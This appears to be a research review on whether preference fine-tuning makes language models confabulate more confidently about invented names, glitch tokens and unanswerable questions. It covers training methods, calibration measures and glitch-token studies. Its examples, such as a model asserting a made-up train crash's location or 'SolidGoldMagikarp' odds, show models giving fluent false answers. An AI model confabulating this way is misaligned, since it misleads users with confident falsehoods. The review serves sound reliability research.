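# Whether preference fine-tuning makes language models confabulate more fluently about degenerate inputs

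## The question, the training stages and the inputs

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further to reply to a person rather than merely continue the person's text. These assistants often reply fluently to questions about things that do not exist.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, asked several assistants for the location of the "Delta Air train crash", an invented event whose name their software had put together from fragments of real ones. Google's Gemma 3 12B replied that the crash, also known as the "North Tarrytown train disaster", had happened in North Tarrytown, New York. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B replied that there did not appear to be a well-documented event of that name. (Even this reply was not clean. Qwen went on to describe a derailment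 near Atlanta airport in 2017, and Jung and Gonen print it as an example of how invented detail can follow an admission of ignorance.)

Gemma's reply is a confabulation, meaning a fluent, specific answer with no basis in what the model learned or was given. Qwen's opening sentence is an abstention, meaning it declines to answer definitively, which a model can do by saying "I don't know", asking for clarification or pointing out the fault in the question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses "confabulation" more strictly, for a confident error that persists however the question is reworded and whatever instructions or sampling settings are used. Studies of fine-tuning rarely test for this, so only the looser sense fits their results.

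The question is whether preference fine-tuning, the part of training that steers a model towards answers people like, moves models from replies like Qwen's towards replies like Gemma's. It might, because a person comparing two answers may favour the one that sounds informed and may be unable to check it. But it might not, because a base model has had no training in declining requests, and developers can teach this in post-training. The two replies above cannot settle the question, because both came from fine-tuned assistants.

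### From base model to assistant

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In the first and longest phase of training, the model processes enormous amounts of ordinary text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token more probable. Dolma, an open dataset for this purpose, contains more than 2.6 trillion tokens from 3.4 billion documents, including web pages, academic papers, books and code. This phase produces a base model, and its objective rewards probable text, so a false sentence that many people write counts as much as a true one.

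Post-training is everything that comes after pretraining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order as supervised fine-tuning, then optimisation on human feedback and, more recently, optimisation against a reward that a program can verify.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses instructions paired with example answers written by people or other language models. The objective is still next-token prediction. For an instruction $x$ and an example answer $y^*$, training lowers $-\ln P(y^* \mid x)$, so the model learns to imitate the example, including its tone and its willingness to answer. The data sets are far smaller than those of the first phase. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists them for two openly documented series of models. Zephyr, which starts from Mistral-7B, used about 200,000 conversations, and Tülu 3, which starts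 from Llama 3.1 8B, used about 940,000 examples.

Preference fine-tuning needs comparisons. Each item holds a prompt $x$, an answer $y_w$ that the judge preferred and an answer $y_l$ that the judge rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to these comparisons. This is a second network that gives an answer a score $r(x,y)$, and its training lowers

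$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

A lead of one point then corresponds to a 73% chance that a judge prefers the higher-scoring answer. Next, the language model $\pi_\theta$ writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

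where the second term penalises drift from a frozen copy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the SFT model. Nothing in this procedure looks up a fact. An answer about an invented train crash earns whatever score its resemblance to well-liked answers brings it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. It lowers

$$-\ln \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

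where $\hat r$ takes the place of the reward model's score. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more probable, relative to the frozen copy, than the rejected one. Zephyr's comparisons come from a set called UltraFeedback, where the judge was another AI model. The "human preferences" behind many open models are therefore preferences at one remove.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program. It uses tasks with checkable outcomes, which in Tülu 3 were mathematics problems and instructions that software can verify were followed. The training method is similar to RLHF, but RLVR is not a form of preference fine-tuning because the reward does not depend on whether anyone likes the answer. The distinction matters because many current assistants have been trained with both.

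Commercial pipelines are more complicated than this sequence. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Llama 3.1 Instruct went through repeated rounds of SFT and DPO, so comparing its base and Instruct versions cannot separate the effects of the two methods. Even when developers release a checkpoint after each stage, the effect of the stage's training objective is mixed with the effect of its data. For example, Tülu's post-training data include the training split of CoCoNot, a collection of prompts that a model ought to decline. If a Tülu checkpoint declines more often than the one before it, the cause may be those prompts rather than the training method.

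### Four kinds of degenerate input

A degenerate input is one for which training gave the model little or no usable signal. That can happen in at least four ways.

An under-trained token is a vocabulary item that appeared rarely or never in the model's training data. Developers commonly build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that is frequent in the first but missing from the second still has its own vocabulary entry, but training barely changes the numbers that represent it. The best-known case is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit user name with its own entry in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. When people asked GPT-3 models to repeat it, the models replied with unrelated words. Researchers call a token with such effects a glitch token.

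Invented names and terms are made of ordinary tokens in a combination that refers to nothing. To get "entermolecule chemistry", Jung and Gonen replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with a fusion of "enteric" and "macromolecule". They discarded every candidate with an exact match in Dolma, which left 62,411 names and terms, though a web search flagged 4.6% of a sample as existing. Unlike a glitch token, an invented term has familiar parts, such as "molecule" and "chemistry", whose associations make it easy for the model to assemble a plausible definition.

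Some questions are incoherent even though every term in them is real or sounds real. BullshitBench v2, a set by Peter Gostev described on the model-ranking platform Arena, contains 100 such questions from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. One legal question is about the "fiduciary intensity" of the paragraphs in a board resolution. A lawyer would recognise "fiduciary" and "board resolution" but could not say what the question means.

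Finally, a sensible question can lack the information needed to answer it. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give for a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. They also made such questions in bulk by taking mathematics and science problems and deleting everything before the final question. The model may have learned all the relevant pharmacology or arithmetic but still lack a number that no training text could supply. If it assumes a 10 kg dog and names a dose, it has confabulated about the prompt rather than about the world.

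Results for one kind of degenerate input should not be assumed to hold for another. An unfamiliar name made of familiar words might leave some trace inside the model that the name is new. If a question omits a weight needed for a calculation, there is no such trace, and the model can detect the omission only by checking what the calculation requires. With a glitch token, the model may not even have the usable representation of the string that it would need to identify the string as unfamiliar.

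Most experiments on fine-tuning and confidence use rare but real facts rather than any of the four. PopQA, a common source, consists of questions generated from Wikidata, each with the number of page views for the subject's Wikipedia article, so that researchers can pick out obscure subjects. These questions have right answers, which the model may have seen a few times in training. A guess may be correct, a wrong answer may come from a half-learned association rather than pure invention, and declining is not always the best reply.

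Jung and Gonen directly tested how well rare facts stand in for invented names and terms. Across 64 combinations of model, data set and question type, abstention rates on invented items correlated at 0.78 with those on real items that occur at most 15 times in Dolma, but at only 0.31 with those on common items, which occur at least 500 times. This is decent support for using rare facts as a proxy, but it leaves a large gap for this report because every model tested was instruction-tuned. The similarity could itself be a product of post-training, and whether base models treat rare and invented names alike remains unknown. The result also doesn't cover glitch tokens or incoherent questions.

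### Three claims to test separately

The suspicion about preference fine-tuning bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them can easily pass for evidence for the others.

There is some evidence against the frequency claim, which is that fine-tuned models confabulate more often than base models. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, and on FaithDial, where replies should stick to a supplied source. The tuned versions hallucinated less on the metrics rated most reliable in the paper. However, neither data set consists of degenerate inputs, and the comparison does not separate the post-training stages.

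The confidence claim is that fine-tuned models are more confident when they confabulate. In *HACK* (2025), about a fifth of the base Mistral model's wrong answers had a certainty of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of Mistral-Instruct's had a certainty of at least 0.9. These were factual questions with real answers, and the comparison again doesn't isolate the effect of any single training stage.

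Preference fine-tuning could make a model confabulate less often but more confidently, so the claim about frequency can be false while the claim about confidence is true. Suppose a base model answers 90 of 100 questions about invented names, typically giving its answers a probability of 0.4, and the assistant built from it answers 50 of them at 0.97. The assistant would look better on a count of all false answers but much worse on a count of only those above a high confidence threshold.

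The stage claim is that the preference stage, rather than SFT or RLVR, is the cause. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant cannot support this claim. Testing it requires either checkpoints from each stage, such as the SFT, DPO and final versions of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) examines, or a purpose-built experiment. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) ran such an experiment, training Qwen3-4B on identical data with different methods. SFT kept confidence in line with accuracy, but DPO and reinforcement learning did not. Using identical data avoids a problem with public checkpoints, where the data and the method change together. However, the experiment started from an already instruction-tuned model, so it shows what DPO does to a finished assistant and only suggests what it does earlier in training.

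### Measures of confabulation and confidence

For an answer of $T$ tokens, the mean per-token probability is

$$\bar p = \big(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T\big)^{1/T},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ given the prompt and the answer so far. It is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Suppose an assistant gives a place name in three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.98 and 0.99. Their product is 0.873 and the cube root of that is 0.956. Huang and colleagues count a wrong answer as a confident error when $\bar p$ is at least 0.95, so this one qualifies if the place is wrong.

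The example also shows two weaknesses of the measure. Only the first token, at 0.90, involved a real choice, and the near-automatic completion of the name raised the average above the threshold. Wordiness has the opposite effect. If the same name follows five filler words with a probability of 0.75 each, $\bar p$ drops to 0.82 and the answer no longer counts as a confident error, although the name itself is just as probable. In the Zephyr series, the SFT checkpoint made only 13 confident errors against the base model's 186, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its longer answers, at about ten tokens against the base model's three.

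Measuring entropy or the logit margin at the first token of the answer avoids the length problem. The entropy, $H = -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$ over the vocabulary, is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The logit margin is the gap between the two highest raw scores. Because the model exponentiates scores to turn them into probabilities, a margin of 2 makes the top token about 7 times as probable as the second, and a margin of 4 makes it about 55 times as probable. Neither measure helps if the first token is "The", so researchers need short answers or a way to find the token that distinguishes one answer from another.

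Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of right answers in bin $m$ and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ the average confidence.

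Suppose an assistant receives ten questions about real things and ten about invented ones. On the real ones it gives seven right answers and two wrong ones, and declines once. On the invented ones it declines four times and makes something up six times. So it gives 15 answers, 7 of them right. Suppose also that five of these answers have confidence 0.60 and three are right, while the other ten have confidence 0.96 and four are right. The first bin has no gap between confidence and accuracy, the second has a gap of 0.56, and the ECE is $\tfrac{10}{15}\times 0.56 \approx 0.37$.

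ECE depends on where the bin boundaries are placed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, also point out that a model can bring it close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. In the example, the model would report 0.47 every time, which doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They prefer the Brier score, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, because its expected value is lowest only when the stated probabilities match the true ones.

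On purely degenerate inputs, ECE equals the model's average confidence, because every specific answer about an invented name is wrong and $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is therefore zero in every bin. ECE on invented names thus measures only how confident the model is, while on rare facts it also depends on how much the model has learned.

Abstention recall is the share of questions deserving an abstention that received one, and abstention precision is the share of abstentions that were deserved. In the example, recall is 4 out of 10, or 0.40, and precision is 4 out of 5, or 0.80. Both are necessary, because a model that declined everything would score a perfect recall and a precision of 0.50. Definitions vary. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, divide by the wrong answers to answerable questions as well, on the ground that the model should have declined those too:

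$$\text{recall} = \frac{N_5}{N_2+N_4+N_5} = \frac{4}{2+6+4} \approx 0.33,$$

where $N_5$ counts deserved abstentions, $N_4$ answers to unanswerable questions and $N_2$ wrong answers to answerable ones. Two papers can thus report different recall for identical behaviour.

Hedging means giving an answer while saying that it is uncertain. There is no standard way to measure it, so researchers count hedged replies by keyword or ask another language model to classify them. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique on a personal blog, quotes a reply from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to the "fiduciary intensity" question. The reply includes the caveat that this "is not a standard legal term", but defines it anyway and builds a scoring scheme on the definition. All three of the benchmark's judge models gave it zero. The same reply might well count as an abstention under Kirichenko and colleagues'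 definition, which accepts "communicating uncertainty or caveats". Arena describes an intermediate grade for replies that flag a problem but still engage with the premise, but the judges did not use it here. Kim and colleagues found that only 23% of the hallucination papers they audited distinguish detecting hallucinations from estimating uncertainty. Many published hallucination rates therefore give little indication of how often the false answers were hedged.

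A reply counted as an abstention can still contain false claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining replies by hand and found that 17% contained false or invented information about something related.

The last measure is agreement across repeated samples. An assistant normally draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same question can bring different answers. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, define the support for an answer $a$ over $m$ samples $A_1,\dots,A_m$ as

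$$s(a) = \frac{1}{m}\,\big|\{\,j : a \in A_j\,\}\big|.$$

If 7 of 10 samples place the train crash in North Tarrytown, the support is 0.7. Khalil and Mourad's system used support as a filter, naming the city where a person died only if at least 40% of 128 samples agreed on it. The sampling temperature, which controls randomness, has to be high enough, because at very low values the samples are nearly identical and agreement is guaranteed. High support means that the model gives the same answer consistently, but it is not evidence that the answer is true.

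These signals can conflict within a single reply. A model may write "I'm not certain, but it may have been Lyon." If it has a strong habit of answering in this form and Lyon is by far its most probable answer, every token can have a probability near 0.97, and the reply counts as highly confident although its wording expresses doubt. Conversely, a model may write "It happened in Lyon" after drawing Lyon at random from five equally likely cities, and nothing in the text shows that the city had a probability of only 0.2. Token probability measures how likely each word was relative to the alternatives, while hedging depends on which words the model produced, and fine-tuning can change either without the other. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add a third signal, the confidence that a model states when asked for a number. Users see only the text, so a finding that preference fine-tuning raises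 token probabilities does not by itself show that they read more assured falsehoods.

### Comparing a base model with an assistant

A base model continues text, so given only "Where was the Delta Air train crash?", it may produce more quiz questions or the opening of a news report. To get an answer, researchers write a prompt that an answer would naturally continue, and the details of that prompt affect what they measure.

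Khalil and Mourad gave their base model complete sentences about the areas of several lakes, followed by one that stopped before the number. For questions that may have no answer, such as where a living person died, about a third of their examples ended in "none", so the prompt showed that "none" was a normal answer. Huang and colleagues put two solved examples before each question, George Orwell for the author of *1984* and Paris for the capital of France, with an instruction to give only the name. That prompt contained no example of declining to answer. How often a base model abstains therefore depends partly on the examples, and results from a single prompt are weak evidence for any claim about that frequency.

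Developers fine-tune assistants on conversations in which special markers, called the chat template, show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Comparisons with base models usually give each model the format that suits its training. Kirichenko and colleagues applied templates only to the tuned models, and *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) gave tuned models a direct question and base models a statement to complete. This is fair to both models, but the difference in results then mixes the effect of training with the effect of format.

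Prompt format can have a large effect. In *Measured or Real?* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B answered about 88% of a set of school science questions correctly with no examples. With two solved examples in the prompt, accuracy fell to 37% under one wording, but it was 90% when the same examples were given as earlier turns of a chat. Templates also narrow the range of a model's answers, which is what confidence measures detect. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), fourteen models asked for a metaphor about time mostly offered a river or a weaver, and gave far more varied answers without the template.

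One remedy is to test the tuned model both with and without its template. *As a Language Model* (2026) defends this design as a way to separate the effects of a model's weights from those of its deployment format. Huang and colleagues tried it on their 22,267 questions, all about real facts. The table gives their counts of confident errors. The last column, calculated from those counts, gives the share of the increase over the base model that remained without the template.

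| Model | Base, two examples | Tuned, chat template | Tuned, bare question | Share of rise remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence, but their counts do not really support this. In two of the three families, most of the rise in confident errors disappeared when the template was removed. Some of the effect does seem to lie in the weights, since confident errors stayed well above the base level in every family. Even that reading is uncertain because the prompts differed in more than the template. The paper describes the first and third prompts as identical, but its appendix shows that the tuned model got the bare question without the two examples or the instruction to give only the name. Without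 that instruction, a model may answer in full sentences, which lower the mean per-token probability for reasons unrelated to doubt. The counts also differ from those in the paper's main comparison, where Qwen3-8B goes from 50 confident errors to 1,768. The direction of the effect looks reliable across these tables, but the split between weights and format remains uncertain.

Khalil and Mourad's comparison is cleaner because they gave the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 27B the same kind of unfinished sentence. On the areas of places, the tuned version was 58% accurate, almost the same as its 59% in chat, while the base version scored 88%. The gap between the versions was therefore due almost entirely to their weights rather than the format. But the test measured recall of real facts, not invention about unreal ones, and it again compared a base model with a finished assistant.

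A base model's "I don't know" is also hard to interpret, because the model produces those words when they are a likely continuation. After a question laid out like a forum post, "no idea, sorry" is a plausible next line whether or not the model has learned the answer. Recent base models may also have learned the phrase from text written by assistants. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out the output of other language models in the training text of base models such as Llama and Mistral, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as comparatively free of it. The raw rate of "I don't know" is therefore a poor guide to whether a base model can distinguish what it has learned from what it hasn't. A better measure is the difference in that rate between questions about well-known names and an equal number about invented names, all asked under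 one fixed prompt. Imitation of forum style would raise both rates together, so a difference between them would require some sensitivity to what the model has learned.

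## Tokens a model has hardly seen, before and after fine-tuning

Under-trained tokens allow a more direct test than the other degenerate inputs, because when a model's training text is public, researchers can count how often a token occurred in it. A small set of measurements from 2023 also bears closely on the question. It gives the probabilities that a base model and two assistants built from it assigned to the same wrong answers about the under-trained token " SolidGoldMagikarp".

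### How a string gets a token but no training

Most developers build a vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE). The algorithm starts from single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary is full, at 50,257 entries for GPT-2. It selects pairs only by their frequency in the sample. The model's own training text is usually larger and more carefully filtered than this sample.

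SolidGoldMagikarp was an active member of r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards together and most comments are just a number. The leading members each posted tens or hundreds of thousands of these comments. The most likely explanation for the token is that the members' names appeared often enough in the vocabulary sample to be given their own entries, and that a later filter removed the comments as worthless text.

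A string can become a token without being common across documents. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several odd tokens of the code model StarCoder2 to single files. One file was a list of solutions for a word game, sorted by dialect, which put "Ostschwizertütsch" into the vocabulary. BPE also keeps intermediate pieces that are rarely used. To build " TheNitromeFan" (another Reddit name), it first had to build " TheNitrome", which stays in the vocabulary even though the text nearly always continues with "Fan" and so uses the longer token.

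A mismatch between the data used to build the vocabulary and the data used to train the model seems to matter most. GPT-NeoX 20B and Pythia 6.7B were trained on the Pile, an open collection, and use a vocabulary built from it. Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 and 14 severely under-trained tokens in them, out of 993 candidates each. They confirmed 178 in OLMo v1.7 7B, which uses the GPT-NeoX vocabulary but was trained on other data.

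### What happens to the embedding

Each vocabulary entry $i$ has an input embedding $e_i$, the list of numbers that stands for it inside the model. These numbers start out random and usually small. In its simplest form, a training step changes them by

$$e_i \leftarrow e_i - \eta\,(g_i + \lambda e_i),$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient (how the loss changes as $e_i$ changes), $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is weight decay, an optional term that shrinks the weights. If token $i$ does not occur in the input at this step, nothing that the model computes from the input depends on $e_i$, so $g_i = 0$. After $t$ steps without the token,

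$$e_i(t) = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\, e_i(0).$$

Without weight decay, the embedding stays at its initial value. Weight decay shrinks it towards zero but preserves its random direction. At a learning rate of $\eta = 0.0003$ and a weight decay of $\lambda = 0.1$, about 5% of the original length remains after 100,000 steps.

The output side is different. To score token $v$ as the next token, the model multiplies its internal state $h$ by an output embedding $u_v$, and the gradient is

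$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_v} = (p_v - y_v)\,h,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability the model gave to $v$, and $y_v$ is 1 if $v$ really came next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never comes next, $y_v$ is always 0, so every step pushes its score down. All such tokens drift in roughly the same direction. This is why a request as simple as "repeat this string" can fail: the token's input vector means nothing, and training has steadily made the token less likely as an output.

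(One complication is that some models, GPT-2 among them, use a single matrix for input and output. The output updates then move the input vector as well, so it doesn't stay near its starting value even if the token never appears.)

Land and Bartolo's detection method relies on these two effects. When the matrices are separate, they rank tokens by the length of the input embedding, shortest first. When the model shares one matrix, they average the embeddings of entries known to be unused, such as placeholders, and rank tokens by how closely their embeddings point in that direction. They then test the top 2% by prompting the model with repetitive text that would make any normal token very likely to come next. They count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% throughout.

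On OLMo v1.7, whose training text is public, the ranking closely matched how often each token actually appeared in that text. The 2% shortlist included 175 of the 191 tokens in the whole vocabulary that failed the prompting test. In most models, confirmed tokens make up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

### What fine-tuned models do with such tokens

The detection test shows that a model can't reproduce a token, but not what it produces instead. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the replies of seven fine-tuned models into five symptoms. Each model had to repeat a token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters, and the token counted as a glitch token if the model failed any one of these tasks. The table gives each symptom's share of the failures on the repetition task.

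| Model | Misspelling | Stated inability | Unrelated answer | Question repeated | Random characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 12.8% | 0% | 9.7% | 24.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.1% | 0% | 1.5% | 16.2% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 23.9% | 72.4% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 27.3% | 0% | 15.5% | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 14.1% | 0% | 10.7% | 25.7% | 49.6% |
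| Mistral 7B Instruct | 10.5% | 0% | 14.3% | 27.8% | 47.4% |
| Vicuna 13B | 21.1% | 0% | 15.2% | 25.0% | 38.6% |

Unrelated answers, such as text-davinci-003's "Distribute" for SolidGoldMagikarp, are the closest to confabulation, but they are a minority everywhere. Most failures are plain garbling, partly because many of the tokens are strings of punctuation (48% of GPT-4's contain no letters), which give a model little to invent a story about.

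The prompts made it very unlikely that a model would admit confusion, so the column of zeros is weak evidence that fine-tuned models never do. In the repetition task, Li and colleagues wrote the start of the answer themselves, beginning with "Of course!", and left the model to fill in the string. The categories also don't cleanly separate admissions of confusion from other replies. In one reply filed under repeated questions, GPT-4 said there seemed to be no string and asked for one, which is an abstention by most definitions. An example of stated inability is GPT-4 declining to repeat a slur, which has nothing to do with confusion. Because the study included no base models, it can't show whether fine-tuning changed any of these shares.

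A more open question can produce something closer to real confabulation. When Li and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 about the game studio "Nitrome", the model received the name as two ordinary tokens and answered appropriately. When they removed one space, so that the question contained the single token "TheNitrome", the model wrote about curry.

Recent models still have glitch tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran the same three tasks on every vocabulary entry of ten open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model failed at least one task on between 11.9% and 19.5% of its vocabulary. In their example, the model described an icon library when given "fort awesome", with a space, but a game about building forts when given "fortawesome", which is a single token.

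These percentages should be interpreted with care, because a token can fail a spelling or counting test without being under-trained. Tang and colleagues found 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, of which 11,733 failed at repetition. Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 556 in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Li and colleagues' list for Vicuna includes "doesn", the front part of "doesn't", which is too common to be a string the model has hardly seen. Their glitch tokens for that model make up 6.7% of all the text in Alpaca, a popular fine-tuning data set.

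Still, *GlitchPatch* contains a useful causal test. Its repair replaces a glitch token with other tokens that spell the same string, without changing the model's weights. On questions about entities whose names contain a glitch token, the share of relevant answers rose from 43.7% to 69.3% on average across five models. The fine-tuning was identical in both conditions, so many of the irrelevant answers must come from the token's representation. But this doesn't explain why the models answered at all instead of asking what the name meant, and Tang and colleagues did not count abstentions.

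The evidence for closed models is thinner. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many under-trained tokens. Some hallucinated a different string and then could not distinguish it from the original, while others produced repetitive output. GPT-4o's new vocabulary introduced new glitch tokens, including fragments of Chinese advertisements. Tang and colleagues cite later reports of glitches in GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6. The GPT-6 report is a user's complaint about an endless loop of repeated tokens, which hardly counts as fluent confabulation.

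### The same tokens in base models

The latest results for base models are from 2023, when Rumbelow and Watkins, who had discovered the SolidGoldMagikarp effect that January, tested whether three such models could repeat strings. Each prompt contained three examples, chosen to cover capitals, digits and leading spaces, followed by the string to repeat. The nonsense strings in the last column were random letters and digits.

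| Base model | Anomalous tokens repeated | English words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

GPT-J copied every random string in the nonsense column, because each consisted of ordinary tokens that appeared many times in its training data, but it failed on four out of five anomalous strings. An inability to copy unfamiliar strings therefore does not explain the models' failures. GPT-J's result also shows that the failure exists before any fine-tuning.

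GPT-J's low score is surprising because the model is about four times the size of GPT-2 XL. The gap is too large to be chance, with 95% intervals of about 13% to 30% for GPT-J and 40% to 61% for GPT-2 XL. A mismatch between vocabulary and training text may partly explain it. GPT-J took over GPT-2's vocabulary but trained on different text, and Land and Bartolo confirmed 200 under-trained tokens in it, against 67 in GPT-2 XL. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is on their list for GPT-J but not for GPT-2. Mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 small did as badly as GPT-J.

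Rumbelow and Watkins also collected free replies to twelve variants of a polite request, such as "Please can you repeat back the string", followed by the token. The base models almost never repeated it. GPT-2 and GPT-J often produced apologies, such as "I'm really, really, really sorry, but I'm unable to do that". Some replies expressed confusion about something unrelated ("I'm not sure if you're a human or a pokemon"). GPT-2 XL sometimes looped, as in one reply that opened with "I am not a human" and then repeated "I am a dragon" until it broke off. Other replies were grandiose, such as "I am the one who is the most powerful in the world".

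Most of the strange outputs came from davinci-instruct-beta, an early version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Its replies were shorter, more varied and more direct, but wrong. Asked to repeat "GoldMagikarp", it answered "You said 'senal'". For "oreAndOnline", it explained how to pronounce "senal". About 15% of many thousands of completions contained " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer" that nobody had asked about. The model also refused some requests, with replies such as "You are not authorized to access this information". In one case, it objected that " volunte" was not a valid string, when the user had typed "Downloadha". A careless classifier would count this reply as pointing out a fault in the question.

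This comparison is weak evidence about fine-tuning, although it fits the suspicion fairly well, with apologies and loops before fine-tuning and specific false statements after it. GPT-2 and GPT-J are not the base versions of davinci-instruct-beta, which is far larger and had different training data. The prompts were instructions, which suited only the model trained on instructions. Apart from the estimate for " newcom", Rumbelow and Watkins chose examples and gave no rates. The base models' apologies, like a base model's "I don't know", may just be likely continuations. The claims to be a dragon or the most powerful being in the world are also inventions.

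The replies were also fragile. Watkins (2024) reran some of the prompts for *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, a retrospective written as OpenAI withdrew the GPT-3 models. In early 2023, davinci-instruct-beta had answered the token "?????-?????-" with the same insult every time. By the end of the year, it repeated the token correctly in about 97% of runs and insulted the user in the rest. OpenAI had apparently changed the weights slightly, and a failure that had looked permanent mostly disappeared.

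Even in early 2023, another prompt produced two different replies about equally often at temperature zero, where the model should always choose its most probable token. This can happen when two tokens are almost tied and tiny numerical differences decide between them. So this fine-tuned model produced bizarre statements with low confidence.

### One error in a base model and two descendants

A fairer comparison is between a base model and assistants made from it. In 2023, this was possible through OpenAI's API, which returned token probabilities for code-davinci-002, a base model, and for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had built from it. The prompt was "Please can you repeat back the string ' SolidGoldMagikarp' to me?", followed by "The word is" and an opening quotation mark, so the next token had to start the word. The two tokens that matter here are "dis", which the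 models completed as "disperse", and "dist", which they completed as "distribute".

| Next token | code-davinci-002 (base) | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dis" | 32.04% | 99.99% | 0.15% |
| "dist" | 32.74% | 0.0000004% | 99.84% |

The error comes from the base model, code-davinci-002, which already assigned the two wrong beginnings a combined probability of 65%. None of OpenAI's four other base models on the API assigned either beginning more than 0.06%, so the error is specific to code-davinci-002 and models derived from it, not a general association with the string.

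Percentages hide how large the change was, because they bunch up near 100. Log-odds don't:

$$\ell(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For "dis", using the unrounded probability of 0.999906, the change from the base model to text-davinci-002 is

$$\ln\frac{0.999906}{0.000094} - \ln\frac{0.3204}{0.6796} \approx 9.27 - (-0.75) = 10.02,$$

which multiplies the odds by about 22,500. For "dist" in text-davinci-003 it is

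$$\ln\frac{0.99836}{0.00164} - \ln\frac{0.3274}{0.6726} \approx 6.41 - (-0.72) = 7.13,$$

which multiplies them by about 1,250.

Part of each change reflects a choice between two nearly equal candidates, and the two assistants favored different ones. Adding the fragments' probabilities together removes that part. The combined probability rises from 64.8% in the base model to 99.99% in text-davinci-002 and 99.98% in text-davinci-003, an increase in log-odds of about 8.7 and 8.2. By this measure, the two assistants became almost equally likely to produce some version of the error. Their preference for different words suggests that fine-tuning didn't teach them anything about the string. It seems to have exaggerated whatever preference already existed, with small accidents determining which word became more likely.

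The results for the other models on the API are less clear. For each model, the search started from a token that the instruct version favoured, then looked up that token's probability in the base models.

| Instruct model | Favoured token | Probability | Highest base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | "Re" | 24.4% | ada, 0.30% |
| text-babbage-001 | "An" | 65.2% | babbage, 0.46% |
| text-curie-001 | "Go" | 11.9% | curie, 2.8% |
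| text-davinci-001 | "inc" | 67.2% | babbage, 0.016% |
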